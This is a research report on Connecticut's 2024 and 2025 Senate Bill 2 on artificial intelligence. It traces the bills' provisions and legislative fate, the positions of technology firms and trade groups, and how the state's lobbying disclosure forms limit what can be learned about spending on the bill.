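# Lobbying records on Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 on artificial intelligence, 2024–2025

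## The AI bill and the positions companies took on it

Connecticut's legislature, the General Assembly, considered two bills called Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), "An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence," one in 2024 and one in 2025. Sen. James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, sponsored both. Each would have regulated businesses that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Each also contained less disputed provisions on workforce training and faked intimate images. The Senate passed both bills, but the House of Representatives voted on neither. Technology companies and trade groups argued over the text in both years, and those that paid for lobbying had to register with and report to the Office of State Ethics, which oversees lobbyists.

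SB 2 grew out of a 2023 law, also Maroney's work, on the state government's own use of AI. That law set up a working group of legislators, industry representatives, scientists and academics. The group agreed on training programs and on penalties for deepfakes. It reached no consensus on rules for private companies, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), an article from the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA), which represents employers in the state. Maroney still put such rules in the opening sections of SB 2, and most of the debate over the next two years was about them.

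### What the bills would have required

The 2024 bill divided responsibility between developers, who build an AI system, and deployers, who use it. A company that sells résumé-screening software is a developer, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Their main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's education, job, credit, health care, housing, insurance or criminal sentence. Both had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which is, roughly, an AI system unjustifiably disfavoring people for traits such as age, color or disability. Developers also had to give deployers documentation on a system's intended use, its training data and the measures against risk, according to Future of Privacy Forum's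 *Setting the Stage*. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each high-risk system's impact, and tell people in advance that such a system would help decide their case. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to explain it and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce these rules. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) describes an exception for deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees that did not train the system on their own data.

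The committee version of the 2025 bill extended the duty of reasonable care to "integrators," companies that build another firm's AI system into their own product, and added requirements for general-purpose AI models. The Senate then adopted an amendment that removed the reasonable-care duty and most of the provisions on developers, integrators and general-purpose models, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025). The remaining provisions mainly required disclosure, starting October 1, 2026. Businesses would have had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious. Deployers of high-risk systems would still have had to give notice before a consequential decision. After an adverse decision, they would have had to state the principal reasons, let the consumer correct any incorrect personal data, and hear an appeal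 if the decision relied on that data. The list of consequential decisions no longer named health care or insurance, and the disclosure rules exempted health plans and health care providers.

### The course of both bills

The legislature's General Law Committee, which Maroney co-chairs, held a hearing on the first bill on February 29, 2024, and approved it unanimously in March. CBIA's *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024) reported that the committee had given enforcement powers to two more agencies, one of them the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. Individuals could have taken complaints to that commission, which CBIA regarded as an indirect private right to sue. On April 17 the Senate amended the bill to remove both agencies' enforcement powers. According to CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), the same amendment required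 companies to notify the attorney general only of discrimination that a system had caused, whereas the committee's text had covered discrimination that was reasonably likely.

A week later, on April 24, the Senate passed the bill 24–12, with every Republican opposed. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* called the vote an unusually public break with Gov. Ned Lamont, himself a Democrat. The bill went on the House calendar but never came to a vote. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) reported that Maroney acknowledged on May 7, the day before the session ended, that the bill would not advance.

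The second bill had its hearing on February 26, 2025, and cleared the committee on March 21. Maroney drafted the amendment that narrowed it, and four Republican senators co-sponsored the amendment. The Senate passed the amended bill 32–4 shortly before midnight on May 14, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor, according to CT Mirror (2025). Sen. Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat and an ally of Maroney, voted yes but said the loss of the language on algorithmic discrimination left "a glaring hole." The House adjourned on June 4 without taking the bill up.

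Governor Lamont never vetoed SB 2, although some trade press reports that he did, because neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version reached his desk. In May 2024 he told reporters that he would veto the bill if it came to him, and CT Mirror reported a second veto threat in 2025. *Lamont Signs 198 Bills, Vetoes 3 This Legislative Session* (Sundqvist, 2025) covers his action on every bill the legislature sent him that year, and SB 2 is not among the three he vetoed.

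### Who took which position

The fullest record for 2025 is the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), in which committee staff summarized each witness's testimony. Two trade groups also gave their views in letters. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote to the committee for the first hearing, and the Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to Maroney the day before the second.

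| Year | Organization | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft, IBM | In favor | Connecticut Public |
| 2024 | Google | Moved from opposed to neutral, according to Maroney | Connecticut Public |
| 2024 | Consumer Technology Association | Opposed | Connecticut Public |
| 2024 | CCIA | Raised concerns; asked for narrower definitions and limits on liability | CCIA |
| 2024 | CBIA | Backed the training programs; had concerns about the rules for business | CBIA |
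| 2024 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Asked the House speaker for more time | CBIA |
| 2025 | Workday | Supported the framework; requested amendments | Connecticut General Assembly |
| 2025 | Business Software Alliance | Requested amendments | Connecticut General Assembly |
| 2025 | Accenture | Took no position | Connecticut General Assembly |
| 2025 | Consumer Technology Association | Requested changes; opposed the rules for general-purpose AI | Consumer Technology Association |
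| 2025 | New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association | Requested amendments | Connecticut General Assembly |
| 2025 | Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Connecticut General Assembly |
| 2025 | State Privacy and Security Coalition | Opposed; requested amendments | Connecticut General Assembly |
| 2025 | CBIA | Requested an exemption for small businesses | Connecticut General Assembly |
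| 2025 | Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | In favor; proposed stronger language | Connecticut General Assembly |
| 2025 | Center for Democracy & Technology, Consumer Reports | Would support with amendments | Connecticut General Assembly |

The technology industry was divided over the bill. In 2024, two of its largest companies favored it, while a trade association of more than 1,000 technology firms opposed it. Google's shift is less certain than the other positions because the evidence for it is a statement by the bill's sponsor on the night of the vote.

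Many of the companies and trade groups that testified accepted some regulation of high-risk AI but disputed who should carry the burden. Workday, which makes human resources software, endorsed the duty of care. But it objected that developers often cannot see customers' data once a system is in use, and so cannot report on how it performs there. It wanted the bill to say that deployers must meet their own legal obligations. (The committee's summary of Workday's testimony names Accenture in several places, apparently by mistake.) The American Staffing Association, whose members buy tools to screen applicants, opposed the 2025 bill and argued that staffing firms have "little or no insight" into how those tools were developed. CBIA had raised a similar concern in 2024 about small employers that buy hiring software off the shelf. It expected these employers to have to tune the software with their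 own data and then lose the small-employer exception.

Two of the trade associations sought to protect general-purpose models, which other companies adapt to many uses. CCIA asked in 2024 that developers and deployers of such systems who had met their own duties under the bill not be liable for what users do with them. The Consumer Technology Association opposed the 2025 requirements for these models because they reached beyond high-risk uses. It also wanted companies to repeat an impact assessment only when they substantially modified a system, rather than every year. Its letter otherwise requested changes to the bill, a milder position than the outright opposition the press had reported a year earlier.

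Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, argued that nobody can determine whether an automated tool or a human being is responsible for a discriminatory outcome. It estimated that compliance in Connecticut would cost about $224 million.

Advocacy groups also pressed for a stronger bill. EPIC's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) backed the bill, but the Center for Democracy & Technology and Consumer Reports withheld their support until the committee closed what they saw as loopholes. The state conference of the NAACP opposed the bill unless amended, for much the same reason. Witnesses disagreed about whether the 2025 text was tougher than its predecessor. The Future of Privacy Forum called it "significantly more expansive" than the version the Senate had passed in 2024, while the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information complained of weaker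 consumer protections and fewer public disclosures. Both were describing the text before the Senate cut it down. Businesses outside the technology industry also objected, with hospitals and bankers opposing the 2025 bill and asking for exemptions.

The 2025 committee report lists no testimony from Microsoft, IBM, Google, or two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. Their absence from the hearing is weak evidence of indifference, since the Consumer Technology Association had sent Maroney three pages of requests.

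### Why neither bill passed

CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) attributed the bill's second defeat to "strong opposition from the business community and the Lamont administration." CBIA argued that a patchwork of state rules would discourage investment, that human review of adverse decisions would be costly, and that Connecticut's nondiscrimination laws already protected consumers. The group had sounded more accommodating at the hearing. CBIA's *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025) listed eight sections that it supported, and committee staff placed its testimony under general comments rather than opposition. By June, however, CBIA was voicing concern about how any substantive regulation of AI use might affect investment, so the Senate's concessions had not won it over.

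The administration presented its objections as its own economic judgment. In 2024, Lamont feared that a burdensome law would mean AI startups would be "in Georgia or Texas" (Fortune, 2024), and he preferred to act together with other states. His commissioner of economic development, Dan O'Keefe, told the committee at the 2025 hearing that the bill would suppress innovation and that a state with 1% of the U.S. population had no reason to be "only the second beyond Colorado" to regulate AI in this way, according to CT Mirror. He supported the sections on training and economic development.

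Maroney's side also blamed the governor. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) attributed the bill's second failure to a veto threat. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2024) had given the same reason for the first.

House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Hartford Democrat, kept the bills from a vote, but his reasons changed. In April 2024 he described himself as stuck between Maroney and the governor, and indicated that he might call the bill unless the administration said outright that it would veto it. By February 2025 he had his own objection, that one other state with such a law was too few ("Colorado's not enough"). After the session he said that Connecticut "is a small state of 3.5 million people" and asked whether it would regulate the moon next (Krechevsky, 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism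 on AI regulation*). Still, CT Mirror reported that in both years he declined to call the bill after Lamont had threatened a veto. The governor's resistance looks like the stronger obstacle in 2024, since Ritter had been open to a vote that April. In 2025 Ritter was already disinclined to call the bill in February, so his own objection may have counted for as much.

It is harder to tell how much companies influenced the governor. Lamont, O'Keefe and CBIA all warned about a patchwork of state rules, but that does not show who persuaded whom, and O'Keefe had been a technology investor before he joined the administration. Industry pressure also may not fully explain the bill's failure, because the bill failed even after the May 2025 amendment removed most of the duties on developers and the general-purpose AI rules that the Consumer Technology Association had opposed.

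Connecticut's AI law came in 2026, with Senate Bill 5.

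## How Connecticut's lobbying filings work

The Office of State Ethics publishes lobbying reports online. The reports contain detailed information about who received the money but very little about which bills it went toward.

### Who has to file

Connecticut uses "lobbyist" for both those who pay for lobbying and those who contact officials, which Alliance for Justice's *Practical Guidance* (2023) calls "a little unusual." A client lobbyist, or client, is the company, association or other body that pays for lobbying on its own behalf. A communicator lobbyist is the person or firm paid to contact officials. An in-house communicator is an employee who lobbies for their own employer. When a software company hires a Hartford lobbying firm, the company is the client and the firm is the communicator.

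Hartford Business Journal (2024) reversed these terms when it described client lobbyists as "people hired to lobby on behalf of others." Client lobbyists are the ones who pay. The article's figure of 1,131 registered client lobbyists in November 2024 is therefore a count of paying clients, not the people they hire to lobby. The newspaper defined the term correctly a year later in *CT ethics board selects 30 lobbyists for audit* (2025).

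Under Connecticut General Statutes' *Lobbyist registration with the Office of State Ethics* (2023), a client must register once it spends or agrees to spend $3,000 on lobbying in a calendar year, and a communicator must register once it receives or agrees to receive that much for lobbying. The threshold applies to lobbying of the legislature and state agencies combined, including supporting costs such as research and polling.

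### Registration

A client registers on form ETH-1B, which the Connecticut Office of State Ethics explains screen by screen in its *Client Lobbyist Guide to the Code of Ethics* (2021). The client names its in-house communicators and outside firms and gives the terms of each firm's pay. It also states whether it will lobby the legislature, state agencies or both, and checks boxes for the issues it expects to lobby on.

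Outside firms and independent lobbyists register on form ETH-1A. They complete a separate form for each client, again with pay terms and issue boxes, according to the Connecticut Office of State Ethics' *Communicator Lobbyist Guide to the Code of Ethics* (2023). In-house communicators register on their employer's ETH-1B instead.

Registration is due by January 15 of each odd-numbered year, or before lobbying begins if that is later, and lasts until the end of the next even-numbered year. The 2024 bill falls in the 2023–24 registration period and the 2025 bill in the 2025–26 period. A client that registered in January 2023 checked the issue boxes on its form more than a year before the hearing on the 2024 bill. The Office of State Ethics tells clients that register in an odd-numbered year to enter two years of a firm's pay, so a sum on a 2023–24 registration usually covers both the 2023 and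 2024 sessions. Clients must amend the form if they change a contract's basic terms or add or drop a lobbyist.

### Financial reports

Once registered, a client reports its spending on form ETH-2D. The office calls this a quarterly report, although one filing covers both the third and fourth quarters. Clients must file it even if they spent nothing. While the legislature is in regular session, a client must also file for any month in which it spent, or agreed to spend, at least $100 on legislative lobbying. Communicators file form ETH-2A once a year, listing the pay, expense reimbursements and sales tax they received from each client, so readers can check the client's figures against the communicator's.

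| Form and period | Due date for 2024 | Due date for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-2D, January | None (session not yet open) | February 10, 2025 |
| ETH-2D, February | March 10, 2024 | March 10, 2025 |
| ETH-2D, March and first quarter | April 10, 2024 | April 10, 2025 |
| ETH-2D, April | May 10, 2024 | May 10, 2025 |
| ETH-2D, May | June 10, 2024 | June 10, 2025 |
| ETH-2D, June and second quarter | July 10, 2024 (quarterly report only) | July 10, 2025 |
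| ETH-2D, July to December | January 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| ETH-2A, full year | January 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |

The ETH-2D dates for 2024 come from the Connecticut Office of State Ethics' *Lobbyist Filing Calendar 2024*. The 2025 dates are based on the standing schedule in the office's client guide, and State and Federal Communications' *Connecticut Legislature Adjourns* (2025) confirms that the last monthly report for that session was due July 10.

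These deadlines left the public with little information while legislators were considering the bills. The Senate voted in April 2024 and May 2025, but clients did not have to report their spending for those months until May 10, 2024, and June 10, 2025, after each session had ended.

Adding up every report can also give a wrong total, because some months may be counted twice. Under Connecticut General Statutes' *Financial reports of registrants. Requirements* (2024), the April report covers the whole first quarter, and the monthly reports are filed in addition to it.

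### What counts as spending

Direct compensation for lobbyists made up $33.1 million of the $34.8 million in total spending reported from January to mid-November 2024, according to Hartford Business Journal. Clients also report a share of the salaries of in-house communicators and other employees who work on lobbying. For an employee who earns $2,000 a month and spends half their time on lobbying-related work, the client reports $1,000. Health insurance and other benefits do not count.

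Clients must also report the fees and travel costs of expert witnesses, advertising that refers to pending legislation, and campaigns that urge other people to contact officials. They must report spending on research, bill-tracking subscriptions and office costs too. A client must generally itemize any benefit worth $10 or more to a public official, giving the date, the amount and the official's name. For a reception open to all legislators, the threshold is $30 per person.

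Reported totals depend partly on how carefully clients record their spending. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system, rose from outside the state's top 20 spenders in 2019–20 to third in 2023–24. It told Hartford Business Journal that its spending had not changed and that meticulous, year-round reporting might explain the rise. Yale New Haven Health's reported total fell by nearly a third between 2021–22 and late 2024, which it attributed to rebidding the contract for its outside lobbying firm. Differences in totals between clients or years are therefore at best a rough measure of lobbying effort.

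Clients have to divide all of this spending between legislative lobbying, which aims to affect legislation, and administrative lobbying, which aims to affect what executive agencies do, including their regulations, contracts and grants. The category depends on the purpose of the lobbying, regardless of which official the lobbyist contacts. State law counts a veto as legislative action, so a company that paid someone to urge Governor Lamont to veto SB 2 would report the cost as legislative. For technology companies that sell to the state, the split should keep the cost of pursuing contracts out of the legislative figure. That figure still combines spending on every bill on which the client lobbied.

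### What stays out

These reports omit or only partly cover several ways of influencing a bill. Connecticut General Statutes' *Definitions* (2024) contains the main exemptions. People who are not paid specifically to lobby and who only testify at public hearings are not lobbyists under the law. A company could send an employee to testify on SB 2 without appearing in the lobbying records, so the witness list does not show which companies were lobbying clients.

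Corporate executives can meet officials without registering under what Hartford Business Journal calls the "five-hour rule." It exempts people who are not paid specifically to lobby and who spend no more than five hours on it. They lose the exemption if, apart from salary, they receive or spend $3,000 or more in a year for lobbying, or if they spend $50 or more for the benefit of an official. Their lobbying is less hidden when the company is already a registered client, because the Connecticut Office of State Ethics tells clients to report a share of salary even for employees who lobby but do not have to register. But that amount goes into a general line for other expenses, so the executive's role would be hard to detect.

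Membership dues are probably the larger gap for the technology industry. The law does not count dues paid to an association as lobbying expenditure, so if a software company's trade group lobbies against a bill, the group reports the lobbying and the company's own report omits its dues. The trade group must name funders who give $3,000 or more a year toward its lobbying only if it exists primarily to lobby, which the office presumes when lobbying makes up more than half of its expenses in any six-month period. Newsletters that an association writes mainly for its members are also exempt.

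Some contact with legislators is not lobbying. Connecticut Council for Philanthropy's *FAQs Lobbying and Advocacy* quotes a 2002 staff letter that allows a client to keep a legislator informed about a project, as long as the client does not intend to influence the legislator's actions. A company that briefed a senator on how its AI products work could try to rely on this distinction, but it would be hard to draw while a bill to regulate those products was pending.

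### Why a reported sum cannot be tied to one bill

The registration and financial forms do not require a client to give a bill number, state whether it supports or opposes a bill, or divide its spending by issue. The registration law, Connecticut General Statutes' *Registration procedure. Fees* (2024), requires only the "areas of legislative or administrative action" on which a client expects to lobby, identified "with reasonable particularity." In practice, these areas are the issue boxes on the form. The law on financial reports requires a client to report the basic terms of its contracts and its expenditures, including the name of a legislator who received a $10 lunch. It does not require the client to name any bill, even when it reports $50,000 in fees.

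The issue categories are too broad to make up for this. The most common in 2023–24 was government finance, which 279 organizations listed, followed by health and hospitals with 272. Business came seventh with 160. None of the top ten was specific to AI or technology, and a client interested in SB 2 might have checked almost any of them. A search limited to technology companies would miss the Connecticut Association of Health Plans, for instance, which told Hartford Business Journal that its work on general business issues included "the artificial intelligence bills."

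New York's lobbying law, by contrast, requires lobbyists to list the bills they worked on by number. Reporters there can see which companies lobbied on a particular AI bill, although a company's reported total may cover many other bills.

Connecticut's forms reveal little about lobbying on any one bill, as an invented example shows. Suppose a software company registered in January 2025 and hired one outside firm for two years at $5,000 a month, solely to lobby the legislature. It checked four issue boxes: business, education, health and hospitals, and economic development. Leaving aside sales tax and expenses, the forms would show the following.

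| Form | Filed by | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-1B | Company | The firm's name, $120,000 in pay over two years, legislative lobbying, four issue boxes |
| ETH-1A | Firm | The company's name and the same pay, with issue boxes checked by the firm |
| ETH-2D, each month from January to June | Company | $5,000 paid to the firm for legislative lobbying |
| ETH-2D, July to December | Company | $30,000 paid to the firm for legislative lobbying |
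| ETH-2A | Firm | $60,000 received from the company in 2025 |

The company paid its firm $30,000 from January to June, when the 2025 bill was considered and failed. The forms would look the same whether all of that money went to work on SB 2 or none did because the firm spent the session on, say, a bill about classroom software. Dividing the money equally among the four boxes, at $7,500 each, would be meaningless because the boxes don't show how much work each issue took, and SB 2 could fit under several of them. Using the yearly total of $60,000 would be even more misleading, since half of it covers months after the House had adjourned without voting on the bill.

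### Penalties and audits

Clients and communicators sign their filings under penalty of false statement. Each violation of the lobbying code can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. Late reports can bring fines of up to $10 a day, up to the same maximum, and an intentional violation can lead to a lobbying ban of up to two years. In 2023 the ethics board settled a case against Seabury, a company that had allegedly failed to register as a client, according to the Connecticut Office of State Ethics' *Enforcement Actions*. A headline in the office's *Press Releases* for that year refers to a second $10,000 penalty against Seabury, over lobbying before the Connecticut Port Authority.

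Most enforcement concerns paperwork. In the 2022–23 fiscal year, the Connecticut Office of State Ethics publicly settled 72 matters, 67 of which involved a failure to file forms properly. It received $48,400 in penalties that year.

The office also audits a random sample of clients each year, along with the communicators who worked for them. It selected ten clients a year for 2019 through 2022 and has selected 30 a year since, according to its *Lobbyist Registration, Filing and Audit Information*. Thirty is fewer than 3% of the clients registered in late 2024. Auditors can inspect contracts, canceled checks and invoices, and each audit ends in a public report. The office takes no formal action on a merely negligent error if the client corrects it.

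"Google LLC and its Affiliates" has been selected for audit twice. It was listed 23rd of 30 in the Connecticut Office of State Ethics' *Client Lobbyists Selected for 2023 Audit* (2022) and ninth in the office's *Client Lobbyists Selected for 2026 Audit by Office of State Ethics* (2025). The office selects clients at random, so neither selection suggests wrongdoing. It is unconfirmed whether Google was audited in either case, or what any audit found. The 2023 selection may have ruled out an audit in 2026, because the office skips any client that was subject to one in the past three years.

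A 2026 audit of Google would be more relevant to SB 2 than a 2023 audit. Audits reach back three calendar years, according to Connecticut Office of State Ethics' *2023 – 2024 Lobbyist Registration*, so a 2026 audit could cover both the 2024 and 2025 sessions, while a 2023 audit would have ended before either session's bill existed. The audit would check whether Google's reports were timely, accurate and complete, and a report can meet that standard without naming any bill.

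### The 2026 changes

Connecticut has since raised some of the reporting thresholds. The governor signed the change, House Bill 5532, on May 19, 2026, according to LegiScan's *An Act Implementing The Recommendations Of The Office Of State Ethics* (2026). The new thresholds took effect on October 1, 2026, and do not change what clients had to report about the 2024 and 2025 sessions.

A client now has to file a monthly report during the session only if it spends or agrees to spend at least $250 in the month, up from $100. The minimum for itemizing a benefit to an official rose from $10 to $20, and the minimum for receptions rose from $30 to $60 per person, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Implementing the Recommendations of the Office of State Ethics* (2026). The law itself, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Implementing the Recommendations of the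 Office of State Ethics* (2026), keeps the $3,000 registration threshold and the five-hour limit, and does not require clients to name the bills they lobby on.

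## What the filings show about technology clients, spending and hired firms

Audit lists, news coverage and lobbying firms' websites confirm that Google and CBIA were registered lobbying clients in Connecticut at some point between 2023 and 2025. They don't confirm this for 15 other companies and trade groups with a likely interest in AI regulation, and they give a spending figure only for CBIA.

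The evidence below does not include the client filings, which the Connecticut Office of State Ethics makes searchable online. It also does not include companies' own disclosures of state lobbying or the records of OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. A client marked "Not found" in the first table may still have registered or spent money.

### Registered clients

Most of the evidence on registration comes from the annual audit lottery, because the office draws names only from clients that were registered within a three-year window. In November 2025 it drew 40 names, including ten reserves, from all clients registered at any time from January 2023 through December 2025. Google was among the 40, and could have been registered for the 2024 session, the 2025 session or both. Any one client had less than a 4% chance of being drawn, so the absence of Microsoft or Amazon from the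 list is almost no evidence that they were unregistered.

The same drawing included Datavant, a health data company, and the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus. Hartford Business Journal's *Office of State Ethics selects 30 lobbyists for audit* (2024) lists four more clients with an interest in technology or data: the job site Indeed, the cybersecurity company Fortinet, Mastercard, and the State Privacy and Security Coalition. All four were registered at some time from 2022 through 2024. The coalition has the clearest connection to SB 2 because it opposed the 2025 bill, but the list does not show whether it was still registered that year.

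TikTok is on the Office of State Ethics (2023) list for 2024 audits. According to Inside Investigator (2023), a Connecticut news site, the names on the list came from clients registered between 2021 and 2023. That period ended before the legislature took up either version of SB 2.

CBIA's spending is known because the group is among the state's largest lobbying clients. By November 2023, it had reported $364,931.47 for that year (Hartford Business Journal, 2023). *Who's paying the most to lobby CT legislators?* (Keating, 2024) puts its total for 2023–24 at more than $700,000.

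| Client | Registration | Reported spending | Outside lobbying firm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At some time in 2023–2025 | Not found | Not found | Connecticut Office of State Ethics |
| CBIA | 2023–24 period | $364,931.47 for 2023, as of mid-November; more than $700,000 for 2023–24, as of November 2024 | Not found; employs its own lobbyists | Hartford Business Journal; Keating |
| Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Meta, Apple, Salesforce, Workday, OpenAI, Anthropic | Not found | Not found | Not found | None |
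| TechNet, Consumer Technology Association, CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, Business Software Alliance | Not found | Not found | Not found | None |
| State Privacy and Security Coalition, Indeed, Mastercard, Fortinet | At some time in 2022–2024 | Not found | Not found | Hartford Business Journal |
| Datavant, Consumer Data Industry Association | At some time in 2023–2025 | Not found | Not found | Connecticut Office of State Ethics |
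| TikTok | At some time in 2021–2023 | Not found | Not found | Inside Investigator |

The state also publishes a dataset of registered lobbyists, *Lobbyist Communicators 2025-2026* (2025), but it may contain little about spending. An earlier edition, the State of Connecticut's *OSE 2023-2024 Lobbyist Communicators*, has columns for each lobbyist's name, address, registration date and organization, but none for clients or pay.

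### Hired firms

The clearest link between a lobbying firm and SB 2 involves health insurers. Robinson+Cole's *Connecticut Government Relations* page says the law firm's lobbying group has represented the Connecticut Association of Health Plans since the early 1990s. Susan Halpin, who co-leads the group, told Hartford Business Journal about the association's work on the AI bills. The page lists Comcast as a client of more than a decade and mentions no AI developers, but it describes only a selection of clients, so others may be missing.

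The Connecticut Bankers Association, which also testified on SB 2, paid Gaffney, Bennett and Associates $120,005 in tax year 2023, before the 2024 session, according to Siviq's *Gaffney Bennett & Associates Inc*, a page compiled from nonprofit tax returns. The returns list the work only as "legislative services." The firm says on its website that it has more than 70 clients, including "numerous Fortune 500 companies" and telecommunications providers, but its home page doesn't name them.

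Kozak & Salina, another Hartford firm, had about 40 clients and had reported just over $1 million in compensation for the 2023–24 period by January 2024, according to Hartford Business Journal (2024). That averages about $25,000 per client for roughly one year, which suggests that a typical client pays little. A technology company paying that amount would fall far below the top spenders in published rankings.

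### Statewide totals

News outlets have published several totals for the 2023–24 registration period, but the totals cover different lengths of time and do not all count the same spending.

| Total | Period given | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32.7 million | 2023, as of late in the year | Compensation | Inside Investigator |
| Nearly $52 million | 2023–24 period, as of January 2024 | Compensation | Hartford Business Journal |
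| $82.2 million | January 2023 to August 2024 | All lobbying spending | Inside Investigator (2024) |
| $34.8 million | January to mid-November 2024 | All lobbying spending | Hartford Business Journal |
| Not found | 2025 | | |

The $82.2 million covers two legislative sessions, only one of which considered SB 2. The $34.8 million is the better comparison for the 2024 bill. It averages about $31,000 for each of the 1,131 clients registered that November.

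Totals taken in August or November probably include little spending after June, because clients' reports for July through December are not due until January. The Connecticut Hospital Association's total was about $3.2 million both in Inside Investigator's figures through August 2024 and in Keating's article that November, which is consistent with this. If so, the $34.8 million mostly reflects the first half of 2024, including the whole session.

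The totals also do not fully match. The $34.8 million for 2024 and the nearly $52 million reported by that January add up to over $4 million more than Inside Investigator's $82.2 million, even though the January figure includes only compensation.

The best available evidence on the number of lobbyists in 2025 is the state's income from registration fees. Connecticut Auditors of Public Accounts' *Auditors' Report, Office of State Ethics* (2026) lists $938,365 in fee receipts for fiscal year 2025, compared with $958,325 for fiscal year 2023, the previous year in which lobbyists had to renew. If fees stayed the same, about as many lobbyists registered for the 2025 session as for the 2023 session. Fee receipts don't measure how much lobbyists spent.

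The Connecticut Project Action Fund, an advocacy group that works on housing and child care, spent $684,979 in the 2025 session, according to Inside Investigator's *The billionaire backed group spending big to reshape Connecticut*. Only the hospital association spent more. Every technology client therefore reported spending less than $684,979 on all bills combined. This is a loose upper limit, because $530,787 of the group's spending went to advertising, and even the electric utility Eversource spent about $300,000 less than the group.

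### The largest spenders and SB 2

Inside Investigator's 2024 analysis found that the ten highest-spending clients from January 2023 to August 2024 spent a combined $10.4 million or so, about 12.6% of the state total. In order, they were the Connecticut Hospital Association, Eversource, Hartford HealthCare, the Partnership for America's Health Care Future Action, the Connecticut Association of Health Plans, ESPN, the Connecticut Bankers Association, Connecticut Children's Medical Center, CBIA and the Insurance Association of Connecticut.

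None of the ten was an AI developer or a technology trade group. Connecticut Children's, in eighth place, had reported nearly $700,000 by November 2024, so any technology client had reported less than that for the period Inside Investigator examined.

The article says the ten clients spent $6.4 million on legislative lobbying, which would be 62% of their spending, but it also gives the share as 85%. The 85% figure is more plausible. The top 20 clients spent $14.8 million, including $12.6 million on legislative lobbying. If the top ten had accounted for only $6.4 million of that $12.6 million, the next ten would have spent more on legislative lobbying than they spent in total.

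Five of the ten submitted testimony on the 2024 version of SB 2. The spending figures below cover all their lobbying. The 2023 column shows spending reported for that year by mid-November, and the 2023–24 column shows spending reported for the two-year period by November 2024.

| Organization | 2023 | 2023–24 | Testimony on SB 2 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Hospital Association | $1,118,666.77 | $3.2 million | Raised concerns; asked for health care to be exempt from the oversight requirements |
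| Hartford HealthCare | $423,814.10 | $1 million | Supported the bill |
| Connecticut Association of Health Plans | Not found | Not found | Asked for an exemption for organizations that must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law |
| Connecticut Bankers Association | $292,897.79 | Not found | Offered to help develop a bill promoting "the responsible use of AI by private industry" |
| CBIA | $364,931.47 | More than $700,000 | Supported some sections and opposed others |

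The largest documented lobbying budgets connected to SB 2 belonged mostly to potential deployers of AI and groups that represent them, rather than to developers. Technology companies may still have spent more on the bill itself, because a company with few other interests in Connecticut could have spent most of a small budget on it.

A large lobbying total is poor evidence of spending on any one bill. The hospital association's $3.2 million, for example, paid for nine registered lobbyists, consultants, media and office expenses, according to Keating. The association lobbied state agencies, testified on nearly 140 bills over two years and monitored hundreds more, on subjects ranging from Medicaid rates to access to diapers. Keating says hospitals were involved in the AI bill but gives no cost for that work.

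Two of the requests were partly met a year later, when the Senate's May 2025 amendment exempted health care providers and health plans from the disclosure rules. Spending totals cannot show whether lobbying by the hospital and health plan associations led to the exemption.

### How much CBIA could have spent on the 2024 bill

CBIA is the best available test of how far a client's spending can be tied to SB 2 because its spending, testimony and other priorities are all on record. In November 2023, its registered lobbyists included Chris Davis, who led its lobbying, its president, Chris DiPentima, and five other in-house lobbyists.

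CBIA had reported spending about $365,000 by November 2023 and more than $700,000 a year later. If both totals ran only through the previous June, CBIA spent roughly $335,000 from July 2023 through June 2024, or somewhat more if the second total was rounded down. This is a rough upper limit on its SB 2 spending during those 12 months.

The actual amount was almost certainly much lower. The $335,000 includes the last six months of 2023 and any lobbying of state agencies. CBIA also lobbied on 45 topics during 2023–24, tied with the Insurance Association of Connecticut for the most among the top ten spenders. Before the 2024 session, Davis told Hartford Business Journal that CBIA would seek to fully restore a business tax credit, end a 10% corporate tax surcharge, reduce small employers' health insurance costs and address the workforce housing shortage.

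CBIA's monthly reports for February through May 2024 would give a tighter limit on its SB 2 spending, because they cover only the months in which the legislature considered the bill. They would also let readers exclude CBIA's lobbying of state agencies, though not its work on other bills. The available limit for the 2025 bill is looser still. CBIA spent less on all its lobbying that session than the Action Fund's $684,979.
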